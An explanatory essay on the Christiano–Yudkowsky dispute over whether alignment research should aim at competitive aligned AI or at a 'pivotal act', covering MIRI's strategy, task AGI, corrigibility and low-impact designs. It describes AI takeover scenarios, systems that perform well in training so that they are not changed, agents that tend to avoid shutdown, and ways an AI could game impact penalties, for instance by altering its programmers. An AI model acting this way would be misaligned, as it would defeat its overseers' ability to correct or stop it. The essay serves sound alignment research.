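# Competitive alignment or a pivotal act: what AI alignment research should aim at

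## The two research targets and how the dispute began

AI alignment research tries to get AI systems to pursue what their developers or users intend, at least well enough that the systems do not act against humanity. Much of this research concerns future artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work humans can, or more. Researchers disagree about which methods are promising and about what those methods should eventually make possible. Paul Christiano thinks researchers should aim for aligned AI that is about as capable as AI built with no regard for alignment. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they should aim for AI that can carry out one specific, very large task that would stop anyone else from building an AGI that destroys humanity.

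Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Christiano came to the subject from academic computer science, completing a doctorate in learning theory in 2017. He then did alignment research at OpenAI, where he eventually ran the language model alignment team, before moving to the Alignment Research Center to work on ways to align future machine-learning systems (Filan, 2021). In April 2024 the US Department of Commerce named him head of AI safety at its new AI Safety Institute.

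Christiano and Yudkowsky had argued at length before the exchange described below. In late 2021 MIRI hosted a series of written debates about the difficulty of alignment and the likely pace of AI progress, and Christiano took part. The last of them, *Shah and Yudkowsky on alignment failures* (2022), was between Yudkowsky and another alignment researcher, Rohin Shah, with comments from several others. One reader of the debates between Christiano and Yudkowsky was puzzled about why their disagreement mattered. The two seemed to agree that alignment might be very hard and that AI companies should be far more careful, and to differ mainly over what the world would look like shortly before the end.

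### The exchange of 2022

Part of the answer came in 2022 from a conversation between Yudkowsky and a few junior alignment researchers. A listener paraphrased it for LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the field's informal debate, and merged the junior researchers into one character called Bob. Yudkowsky read the write-up and allowed its publication, but warned that it left out or garbled a good deal, so it is poor evidence for his exact wording. He did say that he often found himself repeating its central question, which makes it better evidence for that question.

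Bob assumes that somebody has solved "outer alignment", the problem of specifying a training objective that captures what people want. He has an idea for "inner alignment", the problem of getting a trained system to adopt that objective rather than another aim that also scores well in training. He would build a question-answering AI of roughly human ability and then have it construct an agent. Yudkowsky interrupts to ask what Bob wants the system to do, and Bob replies with more about training. When pressed, Bob says he wants a system that shares human values and does not kill anyone, and then he suggests letting the system work out for itself what to do. Yudkowsky answers that this amounts to giving a superintelligent system complete freedom and hoping it is harmless. He wants to settle what the system will do in the world before anyone discusses how to build it.

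Christiano replied in the comments with a deliberately broad answer to Yudkowsky's question. He wants AI to run factories, write software, manage militaries, make policy, enforce the law and forecast the dangers of new technology. He also wants it to advance alignment research and to help AI developers negotiate and enforce agreements that reduce the risk of anyone deploying unaligned AI, meaning AI built by whatever method gives the most capability, with no success at alignment. He wants aligned AI to do this work about as well as unaligned AI would, so that people who rely on it can expect to hold their own in a conflict with a smaller coalition that uses unaligned AI freely.

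He then contrasted two technical problems. The one he recommended was to "build competitive AI that doesn't disempower humanity", and the one he attributed to Yudkowsky's way of thinking was to "build AI that can build nanotech without disempowering humanity". Disempowerment is humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, whether or not anyone dies. Nanotechnology here means molecular-scale machinery, and is an example of how much power Yudkowsky thinks the task would require.

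The two targets are known as competitive alignment and the pivotal act. Competitive alignment is the search for methods for building aligned AI that costs about as much and performs about as well as unaligned AI built with the same technology. A pivotal act is an action, usually carried out with AI, that decisively improves humanity's prospects, typically by preventing others from building unaligned AGI.

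Christiano's two formulas share the same safety condition but differ in the capability they require. Competitiveness is a relative standard that rises whenever unaligned AI improves. The capability needed for a pivotal act is closer to an absolute standard, set by the difficulty of the task. The same work can therefore meet one standard and fail the other. A method that makes a system trustworthy but halves its performance seriously fails the competitiveness standard, but it may be acceptable for a pivotal act if the remaining performance is enough for the task. A method that makes today's models trustworthy without making them less capable or more expensive to run is competitive today, but it brings no pivotal act within reach unless it still works on much stronger systems.

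Rob Bensinger, who lists MIRI as his employer, objected that Christiano had misidentified the point of disagreement. He argued that even if aligned systems exactly matched the strongest unaligned ones, the aligned systems' owners would have to carry out a pivotal act at once or die, because attackers have the advantage. Christiano disagreed, because he expected that people with competitive aligned AI would get a great deal of thinking and governing done before such a crisis arrived, and that deliberate human misuse would by then be a larger part of the problem than misaligned AI.

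### What the two men agree on

Christiano and Yudkowsky both fear AI. Christiano set out their common ground in June 2022 in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, two weeks after Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, a long and very pessimistic essay. Christiano's reply opens with nineteen points on which he says they agree, though Yudkowsky did not co-sign the list.

The most basic of these premises is that powerful AI systems have a good chance of deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity. Christiano has in mind systems that take control to secure their own ends, rather than software that malfunctions. He considers this much more likely than humanity killing itself with destructive physical technologies, and he thinks it could take the form of an abrupt coup that leaves people little opportunity to resist. People can agree that there is a "good chance" of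 this and still disagree about the odds. In an earlier interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he used a figure of around 10 percent for the risk and accepted that many people who care about AI risk would put it higher. He added that the figure covered only a narrow conception of the alignment problem and left out most of what people normally worry about. Yudkowsky is far more pessimistic.

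The men also agree that the danger may arrive without a clear warning. Christiano thinks catastrophically risky systems could plausibly exist soon, and that there will probably be no strong consensus about the risk until such systems already pose a yearly threat to humanity's survival. He also doesn't trust that a consensus would lead to a sensible response. In 2019 he gave even odds that humanity would respond well to a novel problem with very large stakes, and the COVID-19 pandemic lowered his confidence. He expects AI to go from having a large impact on the world to having transformed it beyond recognition in years rather than decades, with a real chance that this takes months.

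Engineers usually make a technology safe by building it, watching it fail and fixing what broke, and a firm whose product fails in obvious ways has to fix it or lose its customers. Christiano expects that companies will be able to build valuable AI products without solving alignment. If he is right, commercial pressure will not force them to solve it before the systems are dangerous, and people will have to settle some of the most important questions by careful reasoning, with less help than usual from visible failures. He still sees a use for experiments, a point on which he and Yudkowsky differ sharply, but he worries that developers can ignore the results and carry on.

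A system could also look safe without being safe, for a more technical reason. Developers train a neural network by repeatedly adjusting it to lower its "loss", a numerical measure of how badly it does on the training task. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that training a system to maximise a reward does not in general produce a system that wants the reward. Past some level of capability, systems with very different motives would all do well in training. A system that wants influence over the world for any reason has cause to perform well, since developers change systems that perform badly. Developers can therefore infer little about a system's motives from a low loss.

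Christiano makes a similar point about kindness. Suppose developers train a system on examples of what a person trying to be nice would do. He thinks the system is still more likely, in the end, to learn to imitate the physical process that produced the examples than to become nice in general. An accurate model of the world is useful everywhere, while a nice disposition helps only where it matches the data, which will contain mistakes.

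Both men also think it would be hard to get everyone to refrain from building powerful AI. Christiano calls "don't build powerful AI systems" a difficult policy problem, because it requires a kind of coordination between states that has often failed even when the stakes were clear and the temptation to cheat was much smaller. Both research targets depend on this premise. If governments could reliably keep everyone from building AGI, aligned systems would have no unaligned rivals to match, and nobody would need an AI to stop the others. Christiano also concedes that no current plan for aligning AI has a particularly high probability of working without a lot of revision, and that many projects meant to help do not address the key difficulties.

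### A disagreement about method

The argument over targets is distinct from the arguments over forecasts. Christiano called both his own preference and Yudkowsky's methodological claims. They concern what a researcher keeps in mind from day to day: which problem to work on next, what counts as progress, and when to abandon an approach. Such claims can be right or wrong even if everyone agrees about how AI will develop.

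Christiano, for example, suspected in his own comment that the disagreement came from Yudkowsky's deep scepticism that competitive alignment is possible at all. He kept competitive alignment as his target anyway, arguing that even someone who shared that scepticism should spend their effort pointing out where proposals fail to be competitive, rather than speculating about what a pivotal act would need.

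The reverse is possible too. Another participant in the thread suggested that even if competitive alignment is probably feasible, researchers might have more influence over the outcome in the cases where it isn't, and that plans for a pivotal act have some value because they assume so little about how easy alignment is. They did not think this would outweigh a large disagreement about feasibility, which seems right. If one approach is very likely to work, preparing for the cases where it doesn't deserves some of the field's effort, but not all of it.

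Forecasts also don't determine which target people closer to Yudkowsky's side choose. One researcher thinks a fairly fast takeoff (the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it) is plausible, but shares some of Christiano's dislike of the phrase "pivotal act". This researcher prefers to speak of building an "AI defense system" against unaligned AI, a term that still implies the system must be highly capable but leaves open what form the defence takes.

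Still, the choice of target depends heavily on beliefs about the world. A commenter on the 2022 exchange reconstructed Yudkowsky's reasoning as follows. A fast takeoff is likely, so somebody has to act before an unaligned superintelligence appears. A safe design therefore matters only if it can do something concrete that makes such an act possible, so researchers should think about the concrete actions their systems will take. This is a sympathetic reader's version, not Yudkowsky's own, but it shows that someone who doubts a fast takeoff loses much of the reason to focus on concrete actions. Christiano made a related complaint that blaming the whole disagreement on vagueness hid its substance, which lies in claims about alignment, AI capabilities and policy. He did welcome the demand that people talk concretely, and thought that some proposals look good only because they stay vague.

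Those claims, together with the demand for concreteness itself, come down to five questions:

- Must researchers say what job an aligned AI will do before they work on how to align it?
- Will one developer pull so far ahead that it could overpower everyone else, or will rivals with nearly equal systems stay close behind?
- If aligned AI is as capable as unaligned AI, can the people who rely on it defend themselves, or does the attacker's advantage make equality too little?
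- Can AI do the research on which survival depends before it becomes capable enough to cause a catastrophe?
- Should a single developer ever use its AI to act on behalf of the whole world, without waiting for governments and other institutions?

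## The case for aiming at a pivotal act

"Pivotal act" has a narrower meaning than the words suggest. The term comes from Arbital, a website where Yudkowsky wrote background material for people entering alignment research. Arbital's *Pivotal act* defines it as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. Hardly anything people do today matters on that timescale, except what affects whether humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) with its future intact.

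The opposite of a pivotal act is an existential catastrophe, an event that makes a large negative difference over the same span. Researchers at first used "pivotal" for both, but this repeatedly left them without a clear word for the actions that win. By late 2021 they were using it only for good events that secure a win or drastically raise the chance of one. In *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific*, the LessWrong writer Raemon dates the Arbital article to 2015 but remembers people discussing the term only from 2020 on. The term spread when MIRI published its debates of late 2021, and Raemon suspects most people picked it up from context without reading the definition.

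### What counts, and what doesn't

Arbital calls "pivotal act" a guarded term, meaning one that people will be tempted to stretch but shouldn't. The temptation arises when somebody shows that a project matters less than its supporters hoped, because the supporters can always answer that it might still be relevant by some indirect route.

Suppose a funder who fears human extinction offers grants for "AI safety". Making something smarter than yourself safe is very hard, so a researcher may prefer to write a paper they know how to finish, on how robotic trucks will put drivers out of work. To qualify for the grant, they argue that unemployment could slow economic growth, that slower growth could make countries more hostile, and that this would make an AI arms race harder to prevent. Each step may be true, but truckers' unemployment is only one of many influences on world growth, which is itself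 only one of many influences on relations between states, so the paper's effect on human survival is minute. Without the guard, Arbital warns, people will raise money by talking about extinction and then do the research that universities would have done anyway.

The theorem prover is a harder case, because it involves a very powerful AI. Its operators keep it in extreme confinement and let it output only machine-checkable proofs of theorems they chose beforehand. A machine checks each proof and then destroys it, so people learn only that the theorem is provable. This prevents most of the ways an untrustworthy AI could do harm, but nobody knows of any set of theorems whose provability would save the world. The device would advance mathematics, which is useful to alignment research, but this repeats the trucking argument. Arbital adds that MIRI would make the prover a research priority if a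 reader thought of a use for it that did put humanity on a path to winning. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, Yudkowsky likewise said that if progress on theorems alone could save the world, it would immediately displace every other line of research, though he wouldn't know how to build such an AI without killing everyone.

Arbital's main positive example is an AI that can build molecular machinery but is forbidden to model human minds in any detail. Its operators tell it to build a device that scans human brains and runs them as software, and they use the device to run fifty researchers at 10,000 times normal speed. At that rate, one calendar month gives each researcher more than 800 years of working time. The fifty might still fail to solve alignment, but Arbital counts the act as pivotal because they go from racing the rest of the world at equal speed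 to having practically unlimited time to check their work. The AI's contribution is also essential rather than one of many similar ones, since without it there would be no uploaded researchers.

Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts also includes enhancing human intelligence until the best enhanced people are qualitatively smarter than anyone alive today, and preventing any hostile superintelligence from appearing. The list does not include curing cancer, which would be wonderful but would leave the alignment problem unchanged. It also doesn't include proving the Riemann hypothesis, making a billion dollars on the stock market, or finding an expensive and unreliable way to add five points to people's IQ. Arbital's two borderline cases are a world government with strong monitoring of dangerous technologies and a widely used gene therapy that would bring everyone up to an IQ of at least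 120.

One way to see which events are pivotal is to picture AI research as dealing cards from a deck. Most cards are ordinary systems, such as ones that play chess or trade shares better, and a few are aces, or superintelligences. A red ace is a good outcome and a black ace is a disaster. A voice assistant is another ordinary card, and the dealing continues after it. This is a reply to the claim people sometimes make that companies will build voice assistants instead of general AI because that is what consumers want. A card that changes the remaining aces from 10 percent red to 90 percent red is pivotal, but one that slows the dealing by 1 percent isn't. Neither is one that raises the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 percent, although Arbital calls that highly desirable.

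It is odd that an extra percentage point doesn't count as pivotal. If the stakes are as high as Arbital claims, one point is worth more than nearly anything else a person could do, and forty such points from forty different projects would be worth as much as a single act that moved the odds from 50 to 90. The term classifies actions by whether they change the strategic situation, which is not quite the same as how much good they do. A commenter on Raemon's post objected that the concept puts an artificial break into a continuous range of actions and nudges people towards heroics. Engineers make a nuclear power plant safe with many layers of defence, and a single dramatic intervention rarely saves one. Bensinger replied that such generalities about complex systems are weak evidence about AGI, which has no precedent. He expects AGI to destroy the world by default, and he sees no smooth process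 that leads from the present to a good future without major deliberate actions. His defence of the concept depends on this forecast, which Yudkowsky argues for.

### The argument for needing one

Yudkowsky made the argument in the essay of June 2022 to which Christiano replied. He wrote it as separate items in a long list of reasons for pessimism. Put in order, the items form a chain:

1. Dangerous capability spreads. GPUs, the chips on which developers train AI, are everywhere, and researchers keep improving algorithms and publishing them. Two years after the leading actor can destroy the world, five others can too. (Empirical.)
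2. Abstaining only delays this. If all the powerful actors hold back together, weaker ones get there later, unless progress in both hardware and software comes to a complete stop across the whole Earth. (Empirical, and partly a judgement about politics.)
3. A weak, safe system does not stop the next developer from building a dangerous one. (Empirical, though close to obvious for a system that does nothing except stay harmless.)
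4. So if humanity is to survive, somebody has to use an aligned AGI to do something very large that prevents others from building an unaligned one, and has to do it while only one or a few actors have AGI. (An inference from the claims above.)
5. Anything that can do this is too powerful to be safe merely because it is weak. (Empirical.)
6. So the developers must run a system that could kill everyone, and they must have designed it successfully not to. (An inference.)

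Yudkowsky illustrates the third step with a sponge, which is safe, but building one does nothing to stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He thinks that most suggestions like "let's only use AI for this harmless purpose" fail in the same way. Using a chatbot to improve public debate, for instance, would leave every other laboratory free to carry on. For the last step, he compares a working AGI to a nuclear reactor core, which stays safe only while people actively maintain the design features that prevent a meltdown.

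The case depends most on the fifth claim. A pivotal act is "weak" if an AI too feeble to be dangerous could perform it. Yudkowsky argues that such an act would have to stop every other AGI project, which people can't do today because those projects have comparable staff and resources and don't want to be stopped. An AI that could stop them would therefore have to work out things that people are not close to working out themselves. He concludes that no weak pivotal acts exist, and remarks that there is no reason why one should.

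This is a good reason to expect such acts to be rare, but it doesn't show that there are none. A calculator does sums faster than any person and endangers nobody, so an AI can exceed people in a narrow respect without being dangerous in general. Whether any such narrow ability could stop other AGI projects is a factual question, and Yudkowsky's evidence that none could is that people have looked for an example and not found one. The argument also overlooks that people may be able to do things in five years that they cannot do today, for reasons unrelated to an AI's intelligence, for example because governments have become frightened.

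Alignment researchers disagree about these steps. In *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022), eight alignment researchers at Google's AI laboratory rated every item in the essay and commented anonymously. One of the claims they rejected most was that somebody must perform a pivotal act. As a group they accepted that the danger has to end at some point, but not that a few people would end it by one discrete, unilateral action. One researcher mostly agreed with Yudkowsky and objected only to the word "act", thinking that a comprehensible strategy carried out at human speed would probably be enough. Another thought people could do what was needed without an AGI.

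Opinions on the supporting claims were more mixed. Several of the DeepMind researchers called it unclear whether the world could cooperate to avoid AGI. One thought that cooperation among Western laboratories was feasible and might suffice, or at least buy time. One agreed with Yudkowsky that weak systems leave the danger in place, while another answered that narrow AI could help people cooperate. One doubted the claim that no weak pivotal act exists, because there may be engineering solutions that need no powerful general agent. These are the views of eight people at one company, some of whom rated the arguments from short summaries alone. Still, few of these informed readers doubted that a misaligned superintelligence could take over, but they did doubt that governments and companies were incapable of stopping its construction by ordinary means.

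The argument also contains a tension, because the faster capability spreads, the more the world needs the pivotal act and the less time anyone has to carry it out safely. Yudkowsky told Ngo in 2021 that, in the best case, only a very few actors would have AGI for a period of three months to two years. Somebody has to align a system and complete the act within that window. Current estimates put the window towards the short end. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues from MIRI's technical governance team estimate that if the United States alone paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the two countries paused together without enforcing the pause elsewhere, the next developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These estimates are for reaching today's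 frontier, not an AGI that could end the world, but they support Yudkowsky's claim that partial abstention gains little time.

### Burning all the GPUs

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is to burn all the GPUs in the world. An AGI would design self-replicating machines of molecular size that spread through the open air, find the GPUs and melt them. Without GPUs, nobody could train a rival AGI.

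Yudkowsky says that he does not advocate this. He uses it as a mild overestimate of how much power an AI would need to stop everyone else, and of the level of machine thinking that goes with that power. The machines would have to work all over the Earth's surface, in complicated surroundings, without hurting people or wrecking anything vital. Getting an AI to manage that safely would be needlessly difficult, so a sensible developer would choose another act. Yudkowsky says he has an easier one in mind but has not named it publicly, because every pivotal act he knows of lies outside the Overton window, the range of policies that people can propose without scandal. If the GPU example outrages somebody, he can truthfully answer that he would never do it, which he couldn't say about the act he prefers.

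Yudkowsky also uses the example to test research proposals, asking how a proposed alignment method could help align a system able to shut down all the world's GPUs. He says many proposals fail because they either work only on systems far too weak for the task or assume a strong enough system without giving any reason to think it would be easy to align.

The example is useful as a rough gauge of power, but because the actual act is undisclosed, other researchers cannot check how much less capability it would need, or whether it would work at all. If it needed far less, methods that fail the GPU test might be good enough for it, and the test would lead people to discard useful work. The only assurance that the gap is small is Yudkowsky's word "mild".

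Melting the chips once would not be enough either, since factories could make more. Raemon complained that people had begun to use "pivotal act" for anything that delays AGI by a few years or decades. A commenter answered that a delay can qualify if somebody has a plan for using it. For example, six years of delay is enough if a second plan is sure to succeed as long as humanity survives for six years after the first AGI. The commenter added that the acts Yudkowsky discusses tend to allow delay for as long as necessary, which is safer because people who confidently promise to achieve something new within a fixed number of years often fail.

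Yudkowsky concedes that solving alignment would still leave a political problem. He has said he can't see the owners of today's big AI laboratories, or their governments, knowingly going along with a deliberate pivotal act. He considers this much less intractable than the technical problem, but does not claim to know how to solve it.

### MIRI's picture of success

In a fundraising appeal, MIRI (2017) described how it thought the world might reach a safe outcome. It started from that outcome, asked what would most likely have brought it about, then asked the same about that cause, and continued back to something people could do now.

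The argument works backward from the goal of a good long-run future for all sentient beings. MIRI said that very little was known about what such a future would look like, and that anyone who rushed to lock in a particular vision of it would probably make catastrophic mistakes. A stable period must therefore come first, to give people time to improve their judgement and solve the full alignment problem for AI that acts on its own. Nobody can deliberate calmly while an AGI might appear any month and kill everyone, so to reach that stable period, somebody must first end the acute risk period.

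MIRI uses "acute risk period" to mean the time during which some actor could build an AGI that destroys humanity and nothing reliably prevents it. To end that period, somebody has to stop the construction of dangerous AGI and keep it stopped. LessWrong's *Acute Risk Period* uses the phrase more broadly, to include the risk of nuclear war. In this sense, the period lasts until humanity has spread across the stars, so that no single act could destroy everyone, which would take centuries at least.

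MIRI thought that ending the acute risk period would require some new technology, and that several plausible future technologies could do it. It thought the most likely way to get one soon enough was to have AGI develop it. This would be a task-directed AGI, a general AI built to carry out limited tasks set by its operators, and it would automate a fairly small set of concrete jobs in science and engineering. That would require someone to build what MIRI called a minimal aligned AGI, a system with only the capabilities needed to end the risk period. MIRI expected alignment to be very difficult and every additional capability to make it harder.

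Two conditions would have to hold for anyone to build such a system. First, the project would need good security, secrecy about its research, ample resources, a commitment to the common good, trustworthy leaders, and a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety. MIRI did not believe that any project at the time met all these requirements. Second, the developers would need to be able to explain what problem each part of their system solves and how the parts interact, just as a security engineer can explain why a well-built program has no unforeseen holes. MIRI thought this would be possible only if leading researchers first deliberately steered towards kinds of AGI that are comparatively easy to understand and align. It did not expect that most kinds could be aligned afterwards without a delay of several years.

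Bensinger's *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"* explains that the chain described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things turned out well. Some readers had mistaken it for MIRI's own plan of work and concluded that MIRI intended to build AGI. MIRI's research concerned only the final step, the steering. It studied gaps in the theory of reasoning and decision-making, hoping to help whoever built AGI choose a design that people could align.

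Other readers misread "minimal aligned AGI" as "minimally aligned AGI", and thought MIRI was telling developers to do as little alignment work as possible. MIRI's advice was to over-engineer the system for safety and also to give it no more ability than the task requires. A good plan should still work, or fail harmlessly, if the system turns out much smarter than its builders intended. One reader asked about a developer who limits a system's ability because of a known, unsolved flaw that the developer expects to appear only in a more powerful system. The reply, in the discussion under Bensinger's post, was that a developer who has to rely heavily on such a limit with a first AGI is probably in a very bad position.

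Reasoning backwards like this finds the single most plausible path to success, but most good futures may still follow other paths. If each of the chain's seven links holds in 80 percent of the good futures that contain the link before it, only about 21 percent of good futures contain the whole chain. MIRI acknowledged in a footnote that other paths to a good outcome were less probable but still probable enough to deserve some of the world's resources. The chain gives a reason to work on alignable designs, but it doesn't show that other paths are hopeless. A researcher who thinks governments will be more competent than MIRI expected could start from the same good future and arrive at different work.

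### How safe the system has to be

Yudkowsky sets a very low standard for safety, which he sums up as "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment". He would accept a powerful AGI that would carry out a pivotal task with less than a fifty percent chance of killing more than a billion people. He doesn't ask for a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that fully shares human values.

He sets the bar there to show where the difficulty lies. He thinks that a system strong enough for a pivotal act, built with present techniques, would kill everyone with near certainty. Almost all the work is in reducing that risk enough to give people a real chance of survival. A team that could do that could probably bring the risk below five percent with only slightly more effort. He would expect people to solve the problem, as they solve other engineering problems, if they had a hundred years and unlimited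 retries, but the first serious failure would leave nobody to try again.

A pivotal act looks more attainable than its scale suggests, because one project has to succeed only once, at one task, with a machine that may be useless for anything else. Christiano's target does not allow the machine to be so limited.

But the bargain is attractive only to someone who shares Yudkowsky's forecast. The fifty percent of outcomes that he would tolerate could include the death of everyone, but that is still far better than near-certain extinction. Someone who shares Christiano's earlier figure of around 10 percent would be foolish to accept the bargain, because the pivotal act would be several times more dangerous than the risk it was meant to prevent. For that person, a pivotal act would have to be far safer to be worth attempting, and it would then lose much of its advantage over Christiano's target.

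### From a pivotal AI to a worldwide halt

Yudkowsky's second step allows one exception, a complete stop to progress in hardware and software everywhere. In 2021 he did not consider this practical, saying that even a handful of major governments could not prevent somebody from building AGI unless they were willing to start nuclear wars over it. He has since come to demand that degree of resolve, asking in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* that nuclear powers accept some risk of a nuclear exchange if that is what it takes to reduce the risk from large AI training runs. In 2025, according to The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies*, he told the *New York Times* that he would call his new book a success if it helped bring about an effective international treaty shutting AI down, and that anything less would be a sad consolation prize.

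Scher and colleagues have drafted such a treaty. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs using more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, a limit that some existing models, such as DeepSeek-R1, have already exceeded. Runs between 10<sup>22</sup> operations and that limit would need approval and monitoring. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of sixteen H100s, leading AI chips that together cost about half a million dollars in 2025, outside a monitored facility. The treaty would also forbid some kinds of research, because better algorithms could make even small training runs dangerous. The halt might last decades. Scher and colleagues believe the treaty would work technically if states adopted it today, but they admit that the political will does not exist.

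None of this refutes the original argument. The drafters agree with Yudkowsky that a pause by a few careful actors achieves little, so they want everyone included. But such a halt would end the acute risk period without any AI performing a task. It closely resembles the monitoring world government that Arbital had listed as a borderline case. By the reasoning about delays, it would become pivotal if people had a plan for the extra years. Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares have one. According to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, they suggest genetically engineering a team of extremely intelligent people to guide humanity through the transition. Arbital's list of potential pivotal acts included powerful enhancement of human intelligence from the start.

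Someone can accept that the world needs a pivotal act and still doubt that alignment researchers should aim to build an AI that performs it. The case for building one depends on the judgement that no treaty will hold, but Yudkowsky and his colleagues now put their effort into securing a treaty.

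## How an AI for one limited task would be designed

An AI built for a pivotal act needs to do only one task, so its design begins with the choice of act. According to Arbital, the central question is which pivotal act would let developers build an AI that does that act and not certain other things, making it much safer to build. This is hard to answer because most acts worth performing require general abilities, and describing how to perform them safely can become arbitrarily complicated.

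In a 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Ngo suggested an AI that makes progress on alignment faster than people can. Yudkowsky thought an AI that engineers nanosystems would be safer, though still lethally dangerous, because an AI that solves alignment has to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail. If anyone deploys a working solution, he expects about 98 percent of it to be keeping the AI from thinking about dangerous topics that the task doesn't require. He expects the other 2 percent to be getting it to think about one dangerous topic without finding a strategy there that kills people.

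He has in mind the task-directed AGI, or task AGI, of MIRI's 2017 account. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* adds that it must be able to complete each order with bounded effort and resources. Bostrom calls such a system a genie, and contrasts it with a sovereign, which pursues long-term goals in the world on its own. A genie can ask its users questions before and during a task, and its developers have to describe only the task rather than everything people value. Arbital estimates that this approach might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". One drawback is that a genie's users face temptation every time they give it an order, whereas with a sovereign people face it mainly during development.

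### Why a first system should accept correction

In 2022 Yudkowsky separated two approaches to alignment. The first is to build a sovereign AI that pursues what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, which he calls coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). People could let such a system run the future without keeping any power to stop it, because its goals would already be right. The second is to build a corrigible AI, which accepts correction and shutdown by its operators. Its goals don't exactly match what people want, but it leaves them in control.

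Yudkowsky thinks present methods can't produce either an AI with good values or one that reliably obeys, for different reasons, and that people underestimate the difficulty by switching between the two goals. Someone who hears that human values are too complicated to teach may answer that the AI only has to obey. If then told that obedience is unstable, the same person may answer that an AI with good values doesn't need to obey.

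A sovereign would have to learn a great deal before anyone could safely switch it on. Developers would have to teach it what people want in situations no person has ever faced, using data from safe, weaker systems and from human raters whom a clever system can fool. A corrigible system is hard to build because shutdown interferes with nearly any goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) formalizes this argument using a small virtual environment from earlier work by Turner and colleagues. On its first move, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right, or shut down for good. Each room offers further choices and shutdown offers none, so agents that act optimally for their goals will tend to avoid shutdown. The result concerns optimal agents across a range of possible goals, and developers don't pick a goal at random, but it does explain why corrigibility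 needs special work. Yudkowsky compares making a system corrigible to training it on arithmetic until it understands how numbers work, then getting it to accept 222 + 222 = 555 as a special case. Training might produce that answer on familiar problems, but he expects it to fail on unfamiliar ones.

Yudkowsky still considers the corrigible system the less hopeless of the two. One alignment researcher disagreed, arguing that an agent's utility function (a numerical ranking of everything that could happen) is a natural concept that should have a short mathematical description, while "without undesirable side effects" is not, because what counts as "undesirable" is very complex. Yudkowsky answered that humans have no known utility function to copy, which is why CEV is necessary.

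A member of MIRI's staff conceded that corrigibility might turn out to be harder than CEV in principle, but still preferred it, arguing that nobody could get CEV running in the short time before a rival's AGI destroys the world. The staff member also thought that if both were built in a hurry and came out 95 percent right, a sovereign would carry a much larger risk of vast suffering than a task system. The second argument seems better to me because it holds even if the two designs are equally difficult.

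Yudkowsky nevertheless advises researchers to think about sovereigns first, because someone who starts with task AGI may overlook problems. Thinking about a sovereign raises nearly all of them, and the researcher can then check which ones are easier to solve for an AI with a limited task.

### The strawberry problem

In Yudkowsky's standard exercise for this kind of design, an AI must put two strawberries on a plate and then do nothing else. The strawberries must be identical down to the level of cells, though not of molecules, and the AI must not cause a disaster along the way.

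Each part of the order poses a separate problem. Nobody today can copy a strawberry cell by cell, so the AI has to be capable enough to invent the technology, and its developers can't rely on it being weak to keep it safe. Making strawberries, and not something else, shows that the developers can direct it towards a goal they chose. Stopping afterwards shows that it is either corrigible or unusually good at understanding what people mean by doing nothing. The ban on disasters adds the problem of avoiding harmful side effects.

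Directing the AI at its goal involves several problems. In *Goal-concept identification*, Yudkowsky considers only how to convey "a strawberry, and not a plastic one", leaving aside side effects and whether the AI would mug somebody for the fruit. Suppose one user holds objects up to a camera while another presses a button whenever the object is a strawberry. The training data then fits two possible goals equally well, strawberries and whatever makes the second user press the button. An AI with the second goal could pursue it without any strawberries, by studying that user's psychology.

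Some readers find the exercise artificial. One pointed out that an AI can't make a strawberry without changing something else in the world, because it must at least take atoms from somewhere and use energy. A defender replied that people could put the materials in a room, or a football stadium if necessary, and ask the AI not to steer anything outside it. The defender also thought the exercise was about as hard as the most promising pivotal acts, and hard in the same way.

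Another critic thought "do nothing else" was an unnatural thing to ask of a trained mind. Training on mazes, for example, builds habits of heading for exits, and those habits will probably develop into goals of solving more mazes. If so, getting an AI to stop may be harder than getting it to do much else that people want. Failure at the strawberry problem would then suggest that single-task machines are hard to build, but it would be weaker evidence about alignment in general.

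### Design ideas and their failures

One way to make a task AGI safer is to leave out abilities it doesn't need. Arbital's *Limited AGI* describes the aim as not running a dangerous search at all, rather than running it and making sure it returns the right answer. This is difficult because an AGI doesn't have separate modules for thinking about cars and planes, so developers can't simply weaken one of them. More power is also useful for almost any task, so developers would have to remove the incentive to gain it in many places. MIRI and its collaborators therefore looked for more general restrictions. *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (Yudkowsky, 2016) collects several of them, using the toy example of an AGI ordered to paint all the cars on Earth pink and do nothing else.

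Arbital's *Low impact* starts from the hope that "large side effect" is a simpler idea than "bad side effect". What counts as bad depends on everything people care about, and a list of forbidden effects would miss anything unlisted that the AI later learns to affect. Developers would instead penalise change in general. In one version, the AI compares the outcome of each plan with the outcome of doing nothing, and the penalty is proportional to the expected distance between the two.

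Suppose an AI has to cure cancer under such a penalty. It could kill enough people to keep the annual death rate unchanged. It could also alter its programmers so that they behave as if it had done nothing. Anything it does will eventually change the weather everywhere, so the penalty may already be at its maximum, and causing a hurricane on purpose would then not increase it. Stuart Armstrong, another alignment researcher, noticed that if two AIs stand ready to do each other's work, each can reason that the other would do the task anyway, and so rate its own impact at almost zero.

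A pivotal act makes this problem worse, because its purpose is to change the future enormously. The developers would have to exempt the consequences they want from the impact measure. If they exempt everything that follows from the completed task, they also exempt pink paint made of nanomachines that go on replicating. To separate acceptable consequences from bad ones, they need the value judgements that low impact was supposed to make unnecessary. Arbital suggests using the measure only to rank a plan's consequences by size, so that operators know which ones to check.

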